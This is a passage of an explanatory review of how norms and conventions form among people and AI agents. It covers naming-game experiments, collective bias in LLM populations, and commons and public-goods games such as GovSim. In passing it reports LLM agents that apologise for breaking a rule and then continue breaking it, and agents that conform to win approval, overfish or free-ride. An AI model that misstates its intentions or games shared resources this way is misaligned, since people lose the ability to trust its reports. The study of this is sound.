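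The model may have inherited its tendency to conform from its training data, which is full of text by people who had reasons to fit in. A later experiment supports the idea that this tendency depends partly on social approval. Language models voted in a simulated meeting on questions with no correct answer. They agreed with their peers more often when the ballot was named rather than secret, or when they were told that their vote would count in a performance review. Five of the six models showed such effects. Models with this tendency might therefore form real norms if other members of the group could reward or punish them.

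### Where the third definition is vulnerable

The conformity case depends heavily on who belongs to the community. Westra and Andrews let the researcher decide this, since a person can belong to a family, a profession and a country at once. Anagnou and Salge exclude the people who wrote the training data, because the agents that show the behaviour have never been able to reward or punish one another for it. Someone who included those writers could say that members of the community did maintain the behaviour in the past.

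The same problem arises with human players. Three strangers who trade chips one for one may be following a norm that their families and colleagues have enforced for years. If researchers made it impossible to reject an unfair offer, the strangers might still trade evenly, and the pattern would survive the second test. Whether it counted as a norm would then depend on which community was meant, the three players or the society they came from.

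The requirement that a norm could have turned out differently also has a drawback. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Normativity* (2026) mentions bans on incest and battery as possible universal features of human norms. If every community ended up with a ban on battery, the ban would fail this third test however strictly people enforced it. One could reply that communities differ in whom the ban protects and which exceptions they allow, but then the result depends on how precisely the researcher describes the behaviour. For example, driving on the same side as everyone else would fail the test because it is the rule in every country, while driving on the right would pass because some countries drive on the left.

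### Does a norm need a sense of obligation?

Suppose every shopkeeper on a street pays a gang for "protection" because the gang smashes the windows of anyone who refuses. The gang's reactions keep the payments going, and the amount might be different on another street. If the gang and the shopkeepers form one community, the arrangement passes all three tests, yet most people would call it extortion. It seems to lack any sense that the shopkeepers *ought* to pay.

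Some researchers consider this sense essential. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science says norms have "noncoercive authority" and set standards that go beyond anyone's current preferences. *The emergence of human prosociality* argues on similar grounds that other primates have nothing resembling norms. A low-ranking chimpanzee leaves a dominant one's food alone, but fear of retaliation is enough to explain that.

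Researchers who take this view often look for punishment by bystanders, since victims who retaliate may only be protecting their own interests. The pricing algorithms would fail this stricter test, because a seller that starts a price war is responding to a threat to its own profits.

Westra and Andrews object that researchers disagree about what the sense of obligation is. Depending on the theory, it may be a rule held in mind, a feeling, a motive to conform for its own sake, or a belief about what others think. If researchers required one of these from the start, they would be assuming an answer to the question they set out to study. Westra and Andrews accept that their own definition has surprising consequences, such as counting the marching of Mormon crickets as a normative regularity. When a swarm runs out of food, the insects march together, each chasing the one in front and fleeing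 the one behind, and those that stop get eaten. Anagnou and Salge's third test would exclude the marching if every starving swarm ends up doing it, but it wouldn't exclude the protection money.

In *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues for a compromise in which compliance and enforcement are enough for *implicit* normativity, while *explicit* normativity also requires commentary. Monsó and Moore (2023), in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, explain commentary as the use of normative language to judge what is appropriate. This distinction suits experiments with groups of people and artificial agents, because researchers can establish from the record of play whether members enforce a behaviour, then investigate separately whether the human members feel obliged to follow it.

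### Measuring norms in people

The simplest way to find out what people consider right is to ask them. But Bicchieri notes that general attitudes are only weakly correlated with behaviour, partly because people often do what others approve of rather than what they want to do. Participants may also give answers that make them look good.

In 2013, the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber introduced a task that pays people to report the group's view instead of their own. Participants read about a situation, such as someone dividing $10 with a stranger, and rate every possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". The experimenter then picks one action at random and pays each participant whose rating matches the most common one. A participant who sees nothing wrong with keeping all the money, but knows that most people think it is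 wrong, earns more by rating it as inappropriate.

Researchers compare actions by converting the four ratings to −1, −⅓, ⅓ and 1 and averaging them. Suppose that, of 20 participants, 12 rate keeping everything as very inappropriate, 6 as somewhat inappropriate and 2 as somewhat appropriate. The average is (−12 − 2 + ⅔) / 20, or about −0.67, which indicates broad disapproval.

The task's main weakness is that it is itself a coordination game, so participants could match each other's ratings by relying on something other than a norm, such as whichever answer seems most obvious. Because participants are paid for matching the most common answer, the task can also hide a minority with different standards. It measures what people think others approve of, but not what they expect others to do.

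Researchers can fill this last gap by asking about each belief separately. For the chip game, the questions might be:

| Question | What it measures |
|---|---|
| What should a player offer for five blue chips? | The participant's own view of what is right |
| What will most players offer? | Empirical expectation |
| What will most players say that one should offer? | Normative expectation |

Researchers can pay participants for accurate answers to the second and third questions, because other participants' offers and answers show who was right. If players expected one-for-one offers but thought others would be equally happy with two for one, the even trades would look more like a convenient rule than a fairness norm. A norm would be more likely if players also expected others to disapprove of uneven offers. To test whether these expectations influence behaviour, researchers could tell some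 players that an earlier group had mostly traded two for one and see whether their offers changed.

Questions like these are less useful for LLM agents. Anagnou and Salge warn that such an agent may apologise for breaking a rule and promise to do better, then carry on as before. They therefore recommend using the agent's later behaviour, not its statements, to judge whether a sanction works.

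## How groups settle on a convention

Governments set some conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, but the meanings of most words arose as people talked to one another, usually a few at a time. Researchers use the naming game to study how this can happen, and people, bots and LLM agents have all played it. It is a coordination game, meaning that players benefit from making the same choice, so an established convention can last without fines or other added penalties.

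### The naming game

The version that Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used with language models works as follows:

1. The computer picks two players at random from the group.
2. Each player chooses a name from the same list without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the names match, both players gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
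4. Both players see what the other chose. Each remembers only its last five encounters.
5. The computer picks another pair, and so on.

Nobody sees what the whole group is doing or earns anything extra if the whole group agrees.

With ten names on the list, two players who choose at random match one time in ten. Each can therefore expect 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50 = −35 points per encounter, so players have a strong reason to look for a pattern. If a share *p* of the other players use a certain name, a player who chooses it earns on average

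100*p* − 50(1 − *p*) = 150*p* − 50.

The average payoff rises with *p*, so the most common name is always the best choice. Suppose there are only two names and 60% of the others use the first. Choosing the first name earns 40 points on average, and the second earns 10. Even if the split is 51 to 49, the more common name is still better by 3 points. Each player who switches to it increases its lead.

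But players don't know *p* and have to guess it from a few encounters, so in a small group, a few lucky matches can put one name ahead.

Groups can agree on a convention without much reasoning. In the standard mathematical model, each player keeps a list of names it has heard. One player says a name from its list to a partner. If the partner's list includes that name, both players delete every other name from their lists. If not, the partner adds it. Groups that follow this rule end up with a single name.

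### How people agree, and how a minority can change their minds

Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli published an experiment with human players in 2015. Flint Ashery and colleagues describe it as the first experimental evidence that shared linguistic conventions can arise spontaneously. According to *Synchronising institutions and value systems*, changing the network of who could meet whom was enough to produce a group-wide convention, without an institution to guide the process.

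Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, then looked for the *critical mass*, the share of committed members needed to overturn an established convention. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, people in random pairs saw a picture of a face and each typed a name for it, earning money if the names matched and losing some if they didn't. Once a group had agreed on a name, the researchers introduced confederates who always used a different one.

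In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25% of the players, an average of 6% of the other players were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25 to 31% confederates, between 72% and 100% of the others were using it. In one matched pair of groups, the new name failed to take hold in one group but succeeded in the other, which had one more confederate.

A quarter is enough, even though the old name is still three times as common, because some players will by luck meet the new name more often than the old one. In the researchers' model, players remember about 12 recent encounters and choose whichever name has done better in them. If a quarter of partners use the new name, a player has about a 1.4% chance of meeting it in at least seven of 12 encounters. Players who do so switch to the new name, which makes everyone else more likely to meet it that often. If only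 15% use the new name, the chance is about 0.07%, and the few who switch will probably soon switch back.

Centola and colleagues stress that the 25% critical mass isn't universal. Their model predicts a smaller one if people have shorter memories, and a slightly larger one if people are attached to the old convention. The largest minority that failed was 21% and the smallest that succeeded was 25%, with only five groups on each side, so the threshold is only approximate, even for this game.

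Ye, Zino and colleagues (2021), in *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, used bots as the committed minority. They ran 20 groups of 12 players, each including two, three or four committed bots. Participants, who did not know about the bots, played members of a company board choosing between two products. After each round, they saw how many of the whole group had chosen each product, rather than just one partner's choice. Once the people had agreed on a product, all the committed bots switched to the other one and stayed with it. In 16 of the 20 groups, the people eventually followed, usually very suddenly.

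This minority looks more powerful than the one in the earlier experiment, but the payoffs also gave players more reason to join it. Players earned a group bonus only if all 12 chose the same product, and the bots never gave way, so players could earn it only by joining them. In the face-naming game, people could go on earning money with the old name as long as most of their partners used it.

Participants were 36 percentage points more likely to choose a product if they had chosen it in the previous round, and 31 points more likely if everyone else had just switched to it. Repeating earlier choices delays change, while following others speeds it up once it begins. Ye and colleagues built both tendencies into a simulation with 1,000 players. A committed minority of more than 25% took over quickly, and one below 19% failed even after 50,000 rounds. Between these figures, the result depended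 on how many of the others were willing to try an unpopular option.

The size of a critical mass also depends on how long researchers wait. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated committed agents that move around a network while the others stay put and copy the majority of their neighbours. In many versions of the simulation, the committed minority always won eventually. A group that keeps its convention throughout an experiment may therefore still change it later.

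### Populations of language models

Flint Ashery and colleagues put 24 copies of the same language model into the naming game, with ten letters of the alphabet as the names. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama, all four of which are now outdated. The instructions described a game with one partner and didn't mention a larger group. The population settled on a single letter with every model, in about 15 rounds for all but the oldest. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

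Some letters won much more often than others. One reason is that agents may prefer a letter from the start. When the list contained the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose "A". But populations favoured certain letters even when agents had no initial preference, a pattern the researchers call *collective bias*.

The researchers traced how this bias develops in Llama 3.1 agents choosing between two letters, Q and M. Agents chose M 50.8% of the time in their first encounter and 48.7% in their second, neither significantly different from half, but 56.3% in their third. They nearly always repeated a letter that had just worked and dropped one that had just failed, but they didn't treat the two letters alike after mixed experiences. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45% of the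 time. This gives M a small lead, which then grows because the more common letter succeeds more often. Testing a single agent before it has played would not reveal the bias.

The researchers also filled every agent's memory with one letter and added agents committed to the other. A letter that populations tended to choose anyway was harder to overturn than its rival. The critical mass of committed agents ranged from 2% to 67%, and Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their weaker letter without any committed agents. Comparisons between models are rough because the 2% figure is one agent in a population of 48 with a shorter memory, while the 67% figure comes from populations of 24. Still, the human figure of about 25% is a poor guide to how many committed agents it takes to change a convention among language models.

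### Are the models repeating their training data?

Researchers have written about coordination games for decades, and language models were probably trained on much of this work. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents may simply be reproducing published results. They showed the game's instructions to 14 models and asked whether the setup resembled anything in social science. Most models recognised a coordination game and identified repeating the same choice as the best move after a match. Many, though fewer, correctly predicted that the group would converge.

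Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation makes players keep a name once it has matched, so further matches are expected. They would be more convinced by a completely new game that could not have been in the models' training data, but they admit that one would be hard to design.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, make three main points in response:

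- Recognising the game doesn't tell an agent which name to choose, because all the names are equally good.
- When asked, every model they tested assumed it had a single partner. If agents kept the first name that worked, as the models recommended, different pairs would stick to different names and the population would never agree.
- Reciting a known result would not explain why the bias differs between models, or why a committed minority can overturn a convention that is working well.

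The reply is convincing about which name wins, since no textbook could have taught the agents to prefer M to Q, but less convincing about why they agree at all. To reach agreement, agents mainly need to repeat what works and change what doesn't, and they could easily have learned that rule from texts about games. Anagnou and Salge make the related criticism that the experimenters told the agents to maximise points and gave points for matching, when existing theory already predicts that such rewards produce conventions. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which conventions these agents favour than of whether they would form any without a reward for matching.

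People can also learn from research on games. Barrie and Törnberg cite evidence that economics students are more likely than others to reach the equilibrium in coordination games.

### Why large populations always choose the same word

Populations of 24 agents favour certain names, but running thousands of language models to see what larger populations do would be very expensive. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) uses a cheaper method. With two words to choose from, each encounter has four possible outcomes, so an agent that remembers up to five encounters can have only 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365 different memories. The researchers recorded how likely a model was to choose each word with each memory, then simulated agents that followed these probabilities. In small populations, the simulated agents behaved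 much like the real models.

The experiments used four models and 11 pairs of words, many of them related to social groups. In populations of 24, interaction sometimes created a preference where agents had started with none, and sometimes strengthened or reversed an existing one. For example, individual Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay".

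The outcome was more predictable in larger populations. GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs in the smallest of four populations, and in 72%, 98% and 100% in the successively larger ones. In general, above a certain population size, every run that reached agreement ended with the same word. This threshold was as low as two agents for one combination of model and words, and about 10,000 for another.

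A few lucky matches can put either word ahead in a small population, but luck averages out in a large one, so a slight but consistent tendency in how agents respond to their memories decides the result. Similarly, a slightly unfair coin is hard to detect in ten tosses but easy to detect in 100,000.

The third test of a norm is whether repeated runs from similar conditions end differently. Small populations pass because either word can win, but populations above the threshold fail because the same word always wins. Anagnou and Salge accept that the convention then no longer counts as a norm. In some cases the losing word would also be stable if a population started with it, but these populations still fail the test because a population that starts without memories never settles on it.

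The test depends on how a group arrived at a behaviour, which can change even if what keeps the behaviour in place does not. A convention can therefore stop counting as a norm because more agents have joined, which is strange when each agent still gains from a match and loses from a mismatch. The result also depends on which conditions researchers treat as similar. When the choice was between "her" and "his", populations of two models settled on "her" and populations of the other two settled on "his". The same convention could pass the test if researchers compared populations of different models, but fail if they compared only populations of the same model.

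Group size may have other effects when agents respond to the opinion of the whole group. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested this in groups of 20 to 500 agents. In larger groups, the majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly, while agents' own bias towards one opinion tended to shrink. This is compatible with the naming game results, because a small bias can still decide the outcome in a large population that starts evenly split. If most agents already share an opinion, the majority's influence may matter more.

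### People and agents in the same group

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied how people and LLM agents form a convention together. Groups of 24 played 40 rounds. In each round, random pairs looked at an abstract shape made of geometric pieces, and each player described it in one English sentence. They then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two sentences were in meaning. This score determined their pay. Participants knew that a partner might be an AI, but not how many AIs were in their group, if any.

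The researchers measured consensus by the average similarity between all the sentences in the final round, with some adjustment for each player's usual style.

| Share of agents | People | Agents | Final consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.73 |

Consensus was slightly stronger with three agents than with none, much weaker with eight or 12, and strong again with 18. The mixed group with three agents described the shape as something familiar, using words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the one with 18 listed parts and properties, using words such as "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". Descriptions were scored from 0 to 1 for how far they compared the shape to something in the real world, and the average was 0.80 with three agents and 0.05 with 18.

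Chen and colleagues explain this by how each side adapted. The agents were copies of the same model, so their descriptions were already similar in the first round. People's first descriptions varied more, and people changed them more during the game. In groups with eight or more agents, people moved towards the agents' descriptions of the shape significantly more than agents moved towards people's. With three agents, the reverse seemed true, but three are too few to be sure.

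The recovery at 75% comes partly from counting people and agents together. A group of 24 has 276 pairs, and with 18 agents, 153 of these are pairs of agents and only 15 are pairs of people. Agents that resemble one another can therefore produce a high score even if the people agree much less. Reporting the similarity among people separately would show how much they agreed with one another.

After the game, people in the group with 18 agents were less satisfied with the final description than people in the group with three. People also reviewed some of their rounds, guessed whether each partner had been human, and said how willing they would be to adopt that partner's description. They were about half a point less willing on a five-point scale if they thought the partner was an AI, but more willing if the description was close to what the whole group was saying. In the group with 18 agents,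 however, people were more willing to adopt descriptions they attributed to an AI, though this result comes from only six people.

The researchers also varied the agents' behaviour in groups of eight agents and 16 people. When they told agents to keep their own wording as consistent as possible, consensus fell by a further 10%, but the agents influenced the ideas in the final descriptions more than the vocabulary. Telling agents to imitate their partners reduced their influence on ideas relative to vocabulary and had no significant effect on consensus.

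A committed third of the group would probably have been enough to change the convention in the face-naming game, but here it made agreement harder. One likely reason is that the confederates in that game all promoted the same word, whereas each persistent agent here kept to its own sentence. People here also had no established convention to replace, so they were still trying out their own descriptions.

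Replacing the agents with a smaller, weaker model from the same family raised consensus from 0.53 to 0.73, slightly higher than in the all-human group. Chen and colleagues think the weaker model's descriptions varied too much from round to round to influence people consistently, so people were free to agree among themselves. More capable agents can therefore make it harder for a mixed group to agree.

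The experiment had 127 participants in eight conditions, which matches exactly one group of 24 players per condition once the agents are counted. All eight groups also described the same shape. The statistical tests compare individuals, but members of a group influence one another, so a significant difference between two groups may come from one early description that caught on by chance. The drop in consensus at intermediate shares of agents is the best-supported result, because it appeared with eight agents, with 12, and in both groups where the researchers changed the agents' instructions. The rise with three agents, the recovery with 18 and the effect of the weaker model each depend on a single group.

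## Rules and punishment in shared-resource games

A catch limit on a shared lake is less stable than a convention, because each fisher can gain by exceeding it while the others comply. Groups that share a resource therefore need a way to enforce their rules. Researchers study methods of enforcement with common-pool resource games, in which players harvest from a stock that regrows, and each harvest leaves less for the others.

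### One lake, five fishers

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a game in which five fishers share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month, every fisher privately decides how much to catch. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-tonne limit. If each fisher takes 10 tonnes from a full lake, the remaining 50 tonnes double to refill it, so they can catch the same amount every month indefinitely.

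Suppose that in the first month one fisher takes 30 tonnes and the others take 10. Only 30 tonnes remain, so the second month starts with 60. What happens next depends on how the fishers respond:

| Second month | Total catch | Stock at the start of the third month |
|---|---|---|
| One fisher tries to take 30 again, the others 10 | 60 (all the fish) | 0 |
| Everyone takes 10 | 50 | 20 |
| Everyone takes 6 | 30 | 60 |
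| Everyone takes 2 | 10 | 100 |

Going back to the old limit isn't enough, because 20 tonnes can't supply five fishers with 10 each, and the lake is empty a month later. The lake refills at once only if everyone takes just 2 tonnes instead. After two months, the greedy fisher then has 32 tonnes instead of 20 and each of the others has 12, so the greedy fisher gains even though the group as a whole loses 20 tonnes.

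Piatti and colleagues use several measures to describe how a group has done:

- **Survival time** is the number of months before the stock falls below 5 tonnes, when fishing ends for good. A game lasts at most 12 months, and the *survival rate* is the share of games that get that far.
- **Efficiency** is the total catch as a share of the most the lake could yield, which is 600 tonnes over 12 months.
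- **Equality** is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 1 if all fishers catch the same amount. For catches of 30, 10, 10, 10 and 10 tonnes, it is about 0.77.
- **Over-use** is the share of individual catches that exceed the sustainable level.

A group can do well on one measure and badly on another. Five fishers who take 1 tonne each survive the whole year, but their efficiency is only 10%. If they split all the fish in the lake in the first month, their efficiency is 17%. Both groups divide the catch equally.

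### Who pays for punishment?

In 2000, the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed that the usual decline in contributions to public goods games reverses if players can pay to reduce one another's earnings. People punished free-riders even when they wouldn't meet them again. In 1992, Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner found in experiments that talking helped groups restrain their harvests from a common-pool resource. Fines alone achieved much less once the researchers deducted their cost, and groups that could both talk and adopt their own system of fines did best. *Punish and Voice* likewise reports that punishment raised cooperation in a public goods game when players combined it with messages about the norm.

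Someone has to pay for punishment, which creates a second dilemma. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests language models in a public goods game with this problem. Seven players each have 20 tokens, and whatever they contribute is multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. If the other six give everything, the seventh ends up with 15.4 more tokens by giving nothing than by giving everything. Players can then spend tokens on punishment, and each token spent takes 3 from the punished player.

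If all six contributors spend one token on punishment, the free-rider loses 18 and would have done better to contribute. If only five do, the free-rider loses 15 and still gains slightly by not contributing. But each contributor would save a token by leaving the punishment to the others. Punishing is therefore a contribution that players can skip, and someone who contributes but never punishes is a *second-order free-rider*.

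One possible way to get players to punish cheats is a *metanorm*, under which players also punish those who fail to punish. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment in which LLM agents developed metanorms, but these sometimes backfired. When the researchers told agents to be very bold and vengeful, almost everyone cheated in two of ten runs, and agents punished those who had tried to punish the cheats.

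### How learning agents come to enforce rules

A learning agent starts with random moves, so before it can enforce a rule it has to learn to recognise offenders, reach them and aim. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) studies how agents learn this in a game where eight of them gather berries of 24 colours. A berry is worth 4 points, but one colour is poisonous. After a delay of 100 steps, an agent that has eaten it earns only 1 point per berry, and by then it is hard to tell which berry caused the drop.

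The researchers trained separate populations under three sets of rules: no taboo, a taboo on the poisonous berry, and taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. When an agent broke a taboo, the other agents saw its colour change. Any agent that was punished lost 35 points. The punisher gained 15 points if the target was marked by this colour change and lost 20 if it was not.

Agents without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison. Agents with two taboos avoided it better than agents with one, although the second taboo was pointless. The agents with two taboos also earned significantly more as a group in the middle of training, but this advantage later disappeared. Some populations with only the useful taboo relapsed into punishing innocent agents, but no population with both taboos did.

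Köster and colleagues think the pointless taboo helped by giving agents more offenders to practise punishing. Agents learned to punish before they learned to avoid forbidden berries, so learning to punish faster also led them to follow the useful rule earlier. The researchers later called this effect *spurious normativity*. Its benefit tended to be larger when the game was more crowded or the poison was harder to identify, though not in every setting they tried.

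The game itself marked the offenders, so agents didn't have to work out what the rules were. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, removed this help. Their agents learned the rules from one another's punishments:

1. Every agent receives a record of each occasion on which one agent could have punished another, including what the potential punisher saw and whether it punished.
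2. Each agent uses this record to train a classifier, which predicts whether the group would punish a given behaviour.
3. An agent earns a bonus for punishing behaviour that its classifier expects the group to punish, and pays a penalty twice as large for punishing anything else.

The researchers tested these agents in two games. One is a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution, in which apples grow only if agents concentrate on cleaning one kind. In the other, agents plant red, green or blue berries, and berries of a given colour grow faster the more of the field that colour covers. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, but all would rather eat than plant.

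In both games, the agents coordinated better and earned more than agents without the classifier. They punished at least as much, so the gain came from choosing better targets. Small accidents early in training could decide which rule a group adopted. Some groups settled on blue berries, which none of their members preferred, and kept punishing those who deviated. Agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did less well, but still better than those without a classifier.

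Both studies avoid the second-order problem by rewarding agents for punishing. In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), agents instead give up some of their own reward when they punish. Each agent learns to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt it most, then punishes harmful actions in proportion to the predicted harm. It punishes less often if punishment hasn't been working. For example, if punishment has failed in three of four periods so far, the probability of punishing falls to 25%.

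These agents quickly learned to leave each other's coins alone in Coins. By contrast, agents using Vinitsky and colleagues' method ended up punishing every action to collect the bonuses, and never learned to pick up coins at all. Most of the new method's success came from choosing the right targets. Without the harm predictor, the group's score in Coins fell from 24.6 to nearly zero, but without the adjustment for failed punishments it hardly changed. (That score leaves out the cost of punishing, which the adjustment is meant to reduce.)

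However, a formula determines when Tang and colleagues' agents punish, so the agents can't learn to leave punishment to others. The results are good evidence that well-aimed punishment can produce cooperation, but they don't explain why a selfish agent would volunteer to punish.

Agents can also learn a group's rules without punishing anyone. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), newcomers infer the rules by watching experienced agents, so the rules persist as the population changes. This explains how agents know the rules but not why they would obey them. In *Normative Modules*, Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) tested whether an LLM agent new to a fruit-harvesting game could work out which of several rule-giving institutions the group obeyed. Agents with a component designed for this found the right institution faster and were better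 at ignoring one that nobody else followed.

### Language models at the lake

In GovSim, five copies of a language model share the lake. After each month's fishing, they see what everyone caught and can discuss it freely. Piatti and colleagues also wrote versions about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river that use the same arithmetic. They tested 15 models, all now outdated. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, made the resource last all 12 months in 53% of games. Most models never did, and the weakest exhausted it in the first month.

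Agents over-used the resource about a fifth more when they could not talk to each other. When they could talk, they mostly negotiated limits or shared information. Punishment and excuses together made up only about 1% of what they said, and they could not impose fines in the game.

To test how well the agents could defend a limit, the researchers let four copies of GPT-4o play for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and equality fell from 0.94 to 0.72. In some games, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

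Piatti and colleagues also added a reminder to each agent's memory that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount. Groups with the reminder survived four months longer on average. The researchers present this as a form of moral reasoning, but the reminder also gave agents the result of a calculation that many of them couldn't do reliably. A better test of the moral idea would be to ask agents "What if everybody did that?" without giving them the number.

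### When agents don't know the payoff rule

Real fishers rarely know exactly how fast a stock regrows, and language models may remember the best strategy from texts about commons games. In 2026, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, therefore hid the payoff rule from their agents. An agent chooses how much effort to put into fishing, and its catch depends on that effort and the current stock. The remaining fish then grow by

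growth rate × remaining stock × (1 − remaining stock / capacity).

The growth rate is 0.2 in the scarce setting and 0.6 in the rich one. In a lake with room for 100 tonnes, a remaining stock of 50 tonnes grows by 5 tonnes in the scarce setting and 15 in the rich one. Agents must also eat a fixed amount each round. Survival time ends when the stock collapses or the first agent starves, so a group can fail by fishing too little as well as too much.

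After fishing, agents can pay to punish another agent. They also see how well a few others have done, propose a rule in ordinary language, and vote on the proposals. In a simpler version with rule-based agents, low earners copy the strategies of high earners. The LLM agents draw their own conclusions from others' results instead of copying strategies directly.

Gupta and colleagues tested seven models for up to 50 rounds, with ten runs in each condition. Agents began with either an altruistic belief, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or a selfish one, such as catching as much as possible while fish were plentiful. In the scarce setting, larger models such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 tended to survive longer if they started out altruistic, while smaller models collapsed early either way. But only one pair of models differed significantly in overall survival.

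In the rich setting, DeepSeek-R1 survived significantly longer than every other model, often reaching the 50-round limit. It adjusted its target effort early and later raised it cautiously. GPT-4o barely changed its target. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 typically lasted about 30 rounds. Smaller models often did better with selfish beliefs, because altruistic groups sometimes caught too little and starved. Restraint is therefore a poor measure of cooperation unless researchers also know how much fishing the lake can support.

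In tests with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen model, the researchers then removed the vote, the information about others' results, or both. Groups with neither survived for 16 rounds on average, and groups that only saw others' results survived for 18. Groups that could only vote lasted 27 rounds, or 38 if they started out selfish. Seeing who has caught the most can encourage others to overfish, which may be why this information helped so little on its own.

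### Laws that decide who stays

The winning rule in that experiment was a sentence, and agents judged for themselves whether someone had broken it. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) extended GovSim so that agents could write laws as short computer programs. A checker tests each law, the agents vote on it, and the game automatically enforces it if it passes. Laws can cap catches, impose fines, redistribute savings or expel a member. Agents no longer have to volunteer to punish others, but a majority still has to pass each law.

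Each agent needs 7 tonnes per round, so the group of five needs 35. When resources are plentiful, the lake can supply 50. In the harshest setting, its capacity gradually falls to 56 tonnes, which yields 28 per round, enough for exactly four agents. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, and counted a game as a success if it lasted 12 rounds without any agent starving. A group could therefore still succeed after expelling a member.

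When fish were plentiful, the success rate was 52.5% without laws and 75% with them, but the difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.21). In the harshest setting, the rate was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them. Agents often proposed laws that would have reduced the number of members to feed, but voted them down. Only 1.6% of proposals passed when the preview of the law named the member it would expel.

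In a controlled test, voters passed the same expulsion law 8% of the time when the ballot preview named the victim and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. Showing voters the full program did not eliminate the difference, even though most described the expulsion in their own words.

Two changes each raised the success rate in the harshest setting to 27.5% (11 of 40 games), but the groups succeeded in different ways. One change gave the group a treasury of 100 tonnes. This was enough to cover the shortfall of 7 tonnes per round and feed the fifth agent throughout the game, but only if the group passed a law to share it out. With the treasury, 10 of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. The other change let the models reason at length before acting, and all 11 successful groups expelled someone.

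### Do reasoning models contribute less?

Longer reasoning helped those groups survive, but some reasoning models have contributed little in public goods games. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had groups of seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of the game described earlier. In every round, each agent chose between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and one that didn't. The researchers compared the agents' results with those of people in an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues.

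| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort* | 12.6 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 0.22 |
| o1-preview* | 9.2 | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 0.60 |

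*One run only; the other models had five.

The five reasoning models, listed in the bottom rows, all contributed less than the other models. This doesn't establish that reasoning was the cause, because the reasoning models all came from OpenAI and differed from the others in other ways too. Within o3-mini, more reasoning effort went with *higher* contributions, although the high-effort figure comes from one run.

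Every model also preferred rewards to punishments, whereas people mostly punished. A reward moves one token from one player to another without changing the group's total, while a punishment destroys four tokens. The models' approach therefore loses fewer tokens, but it may not deter a determined free-rider.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. In games played once, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always defected. Gemini defected with or without reasoning, so low cooperation is no longer limited to reasoning models. GPT-4o, the oldest model tested, still cooperated about half the time in three of the games.

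However, the researchers had told every model to maximise its own points, and defecting is the best way to do that in a game played once. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave no such instruction. The newer results show that current models can find the selfish strategy when told to maximise their points, but not how often they would choose it without that instruction. Some newer models cooperate often when they have a reason to, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in the repeated prisoner's dilemma described in the first section.

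### Making cooperation pay

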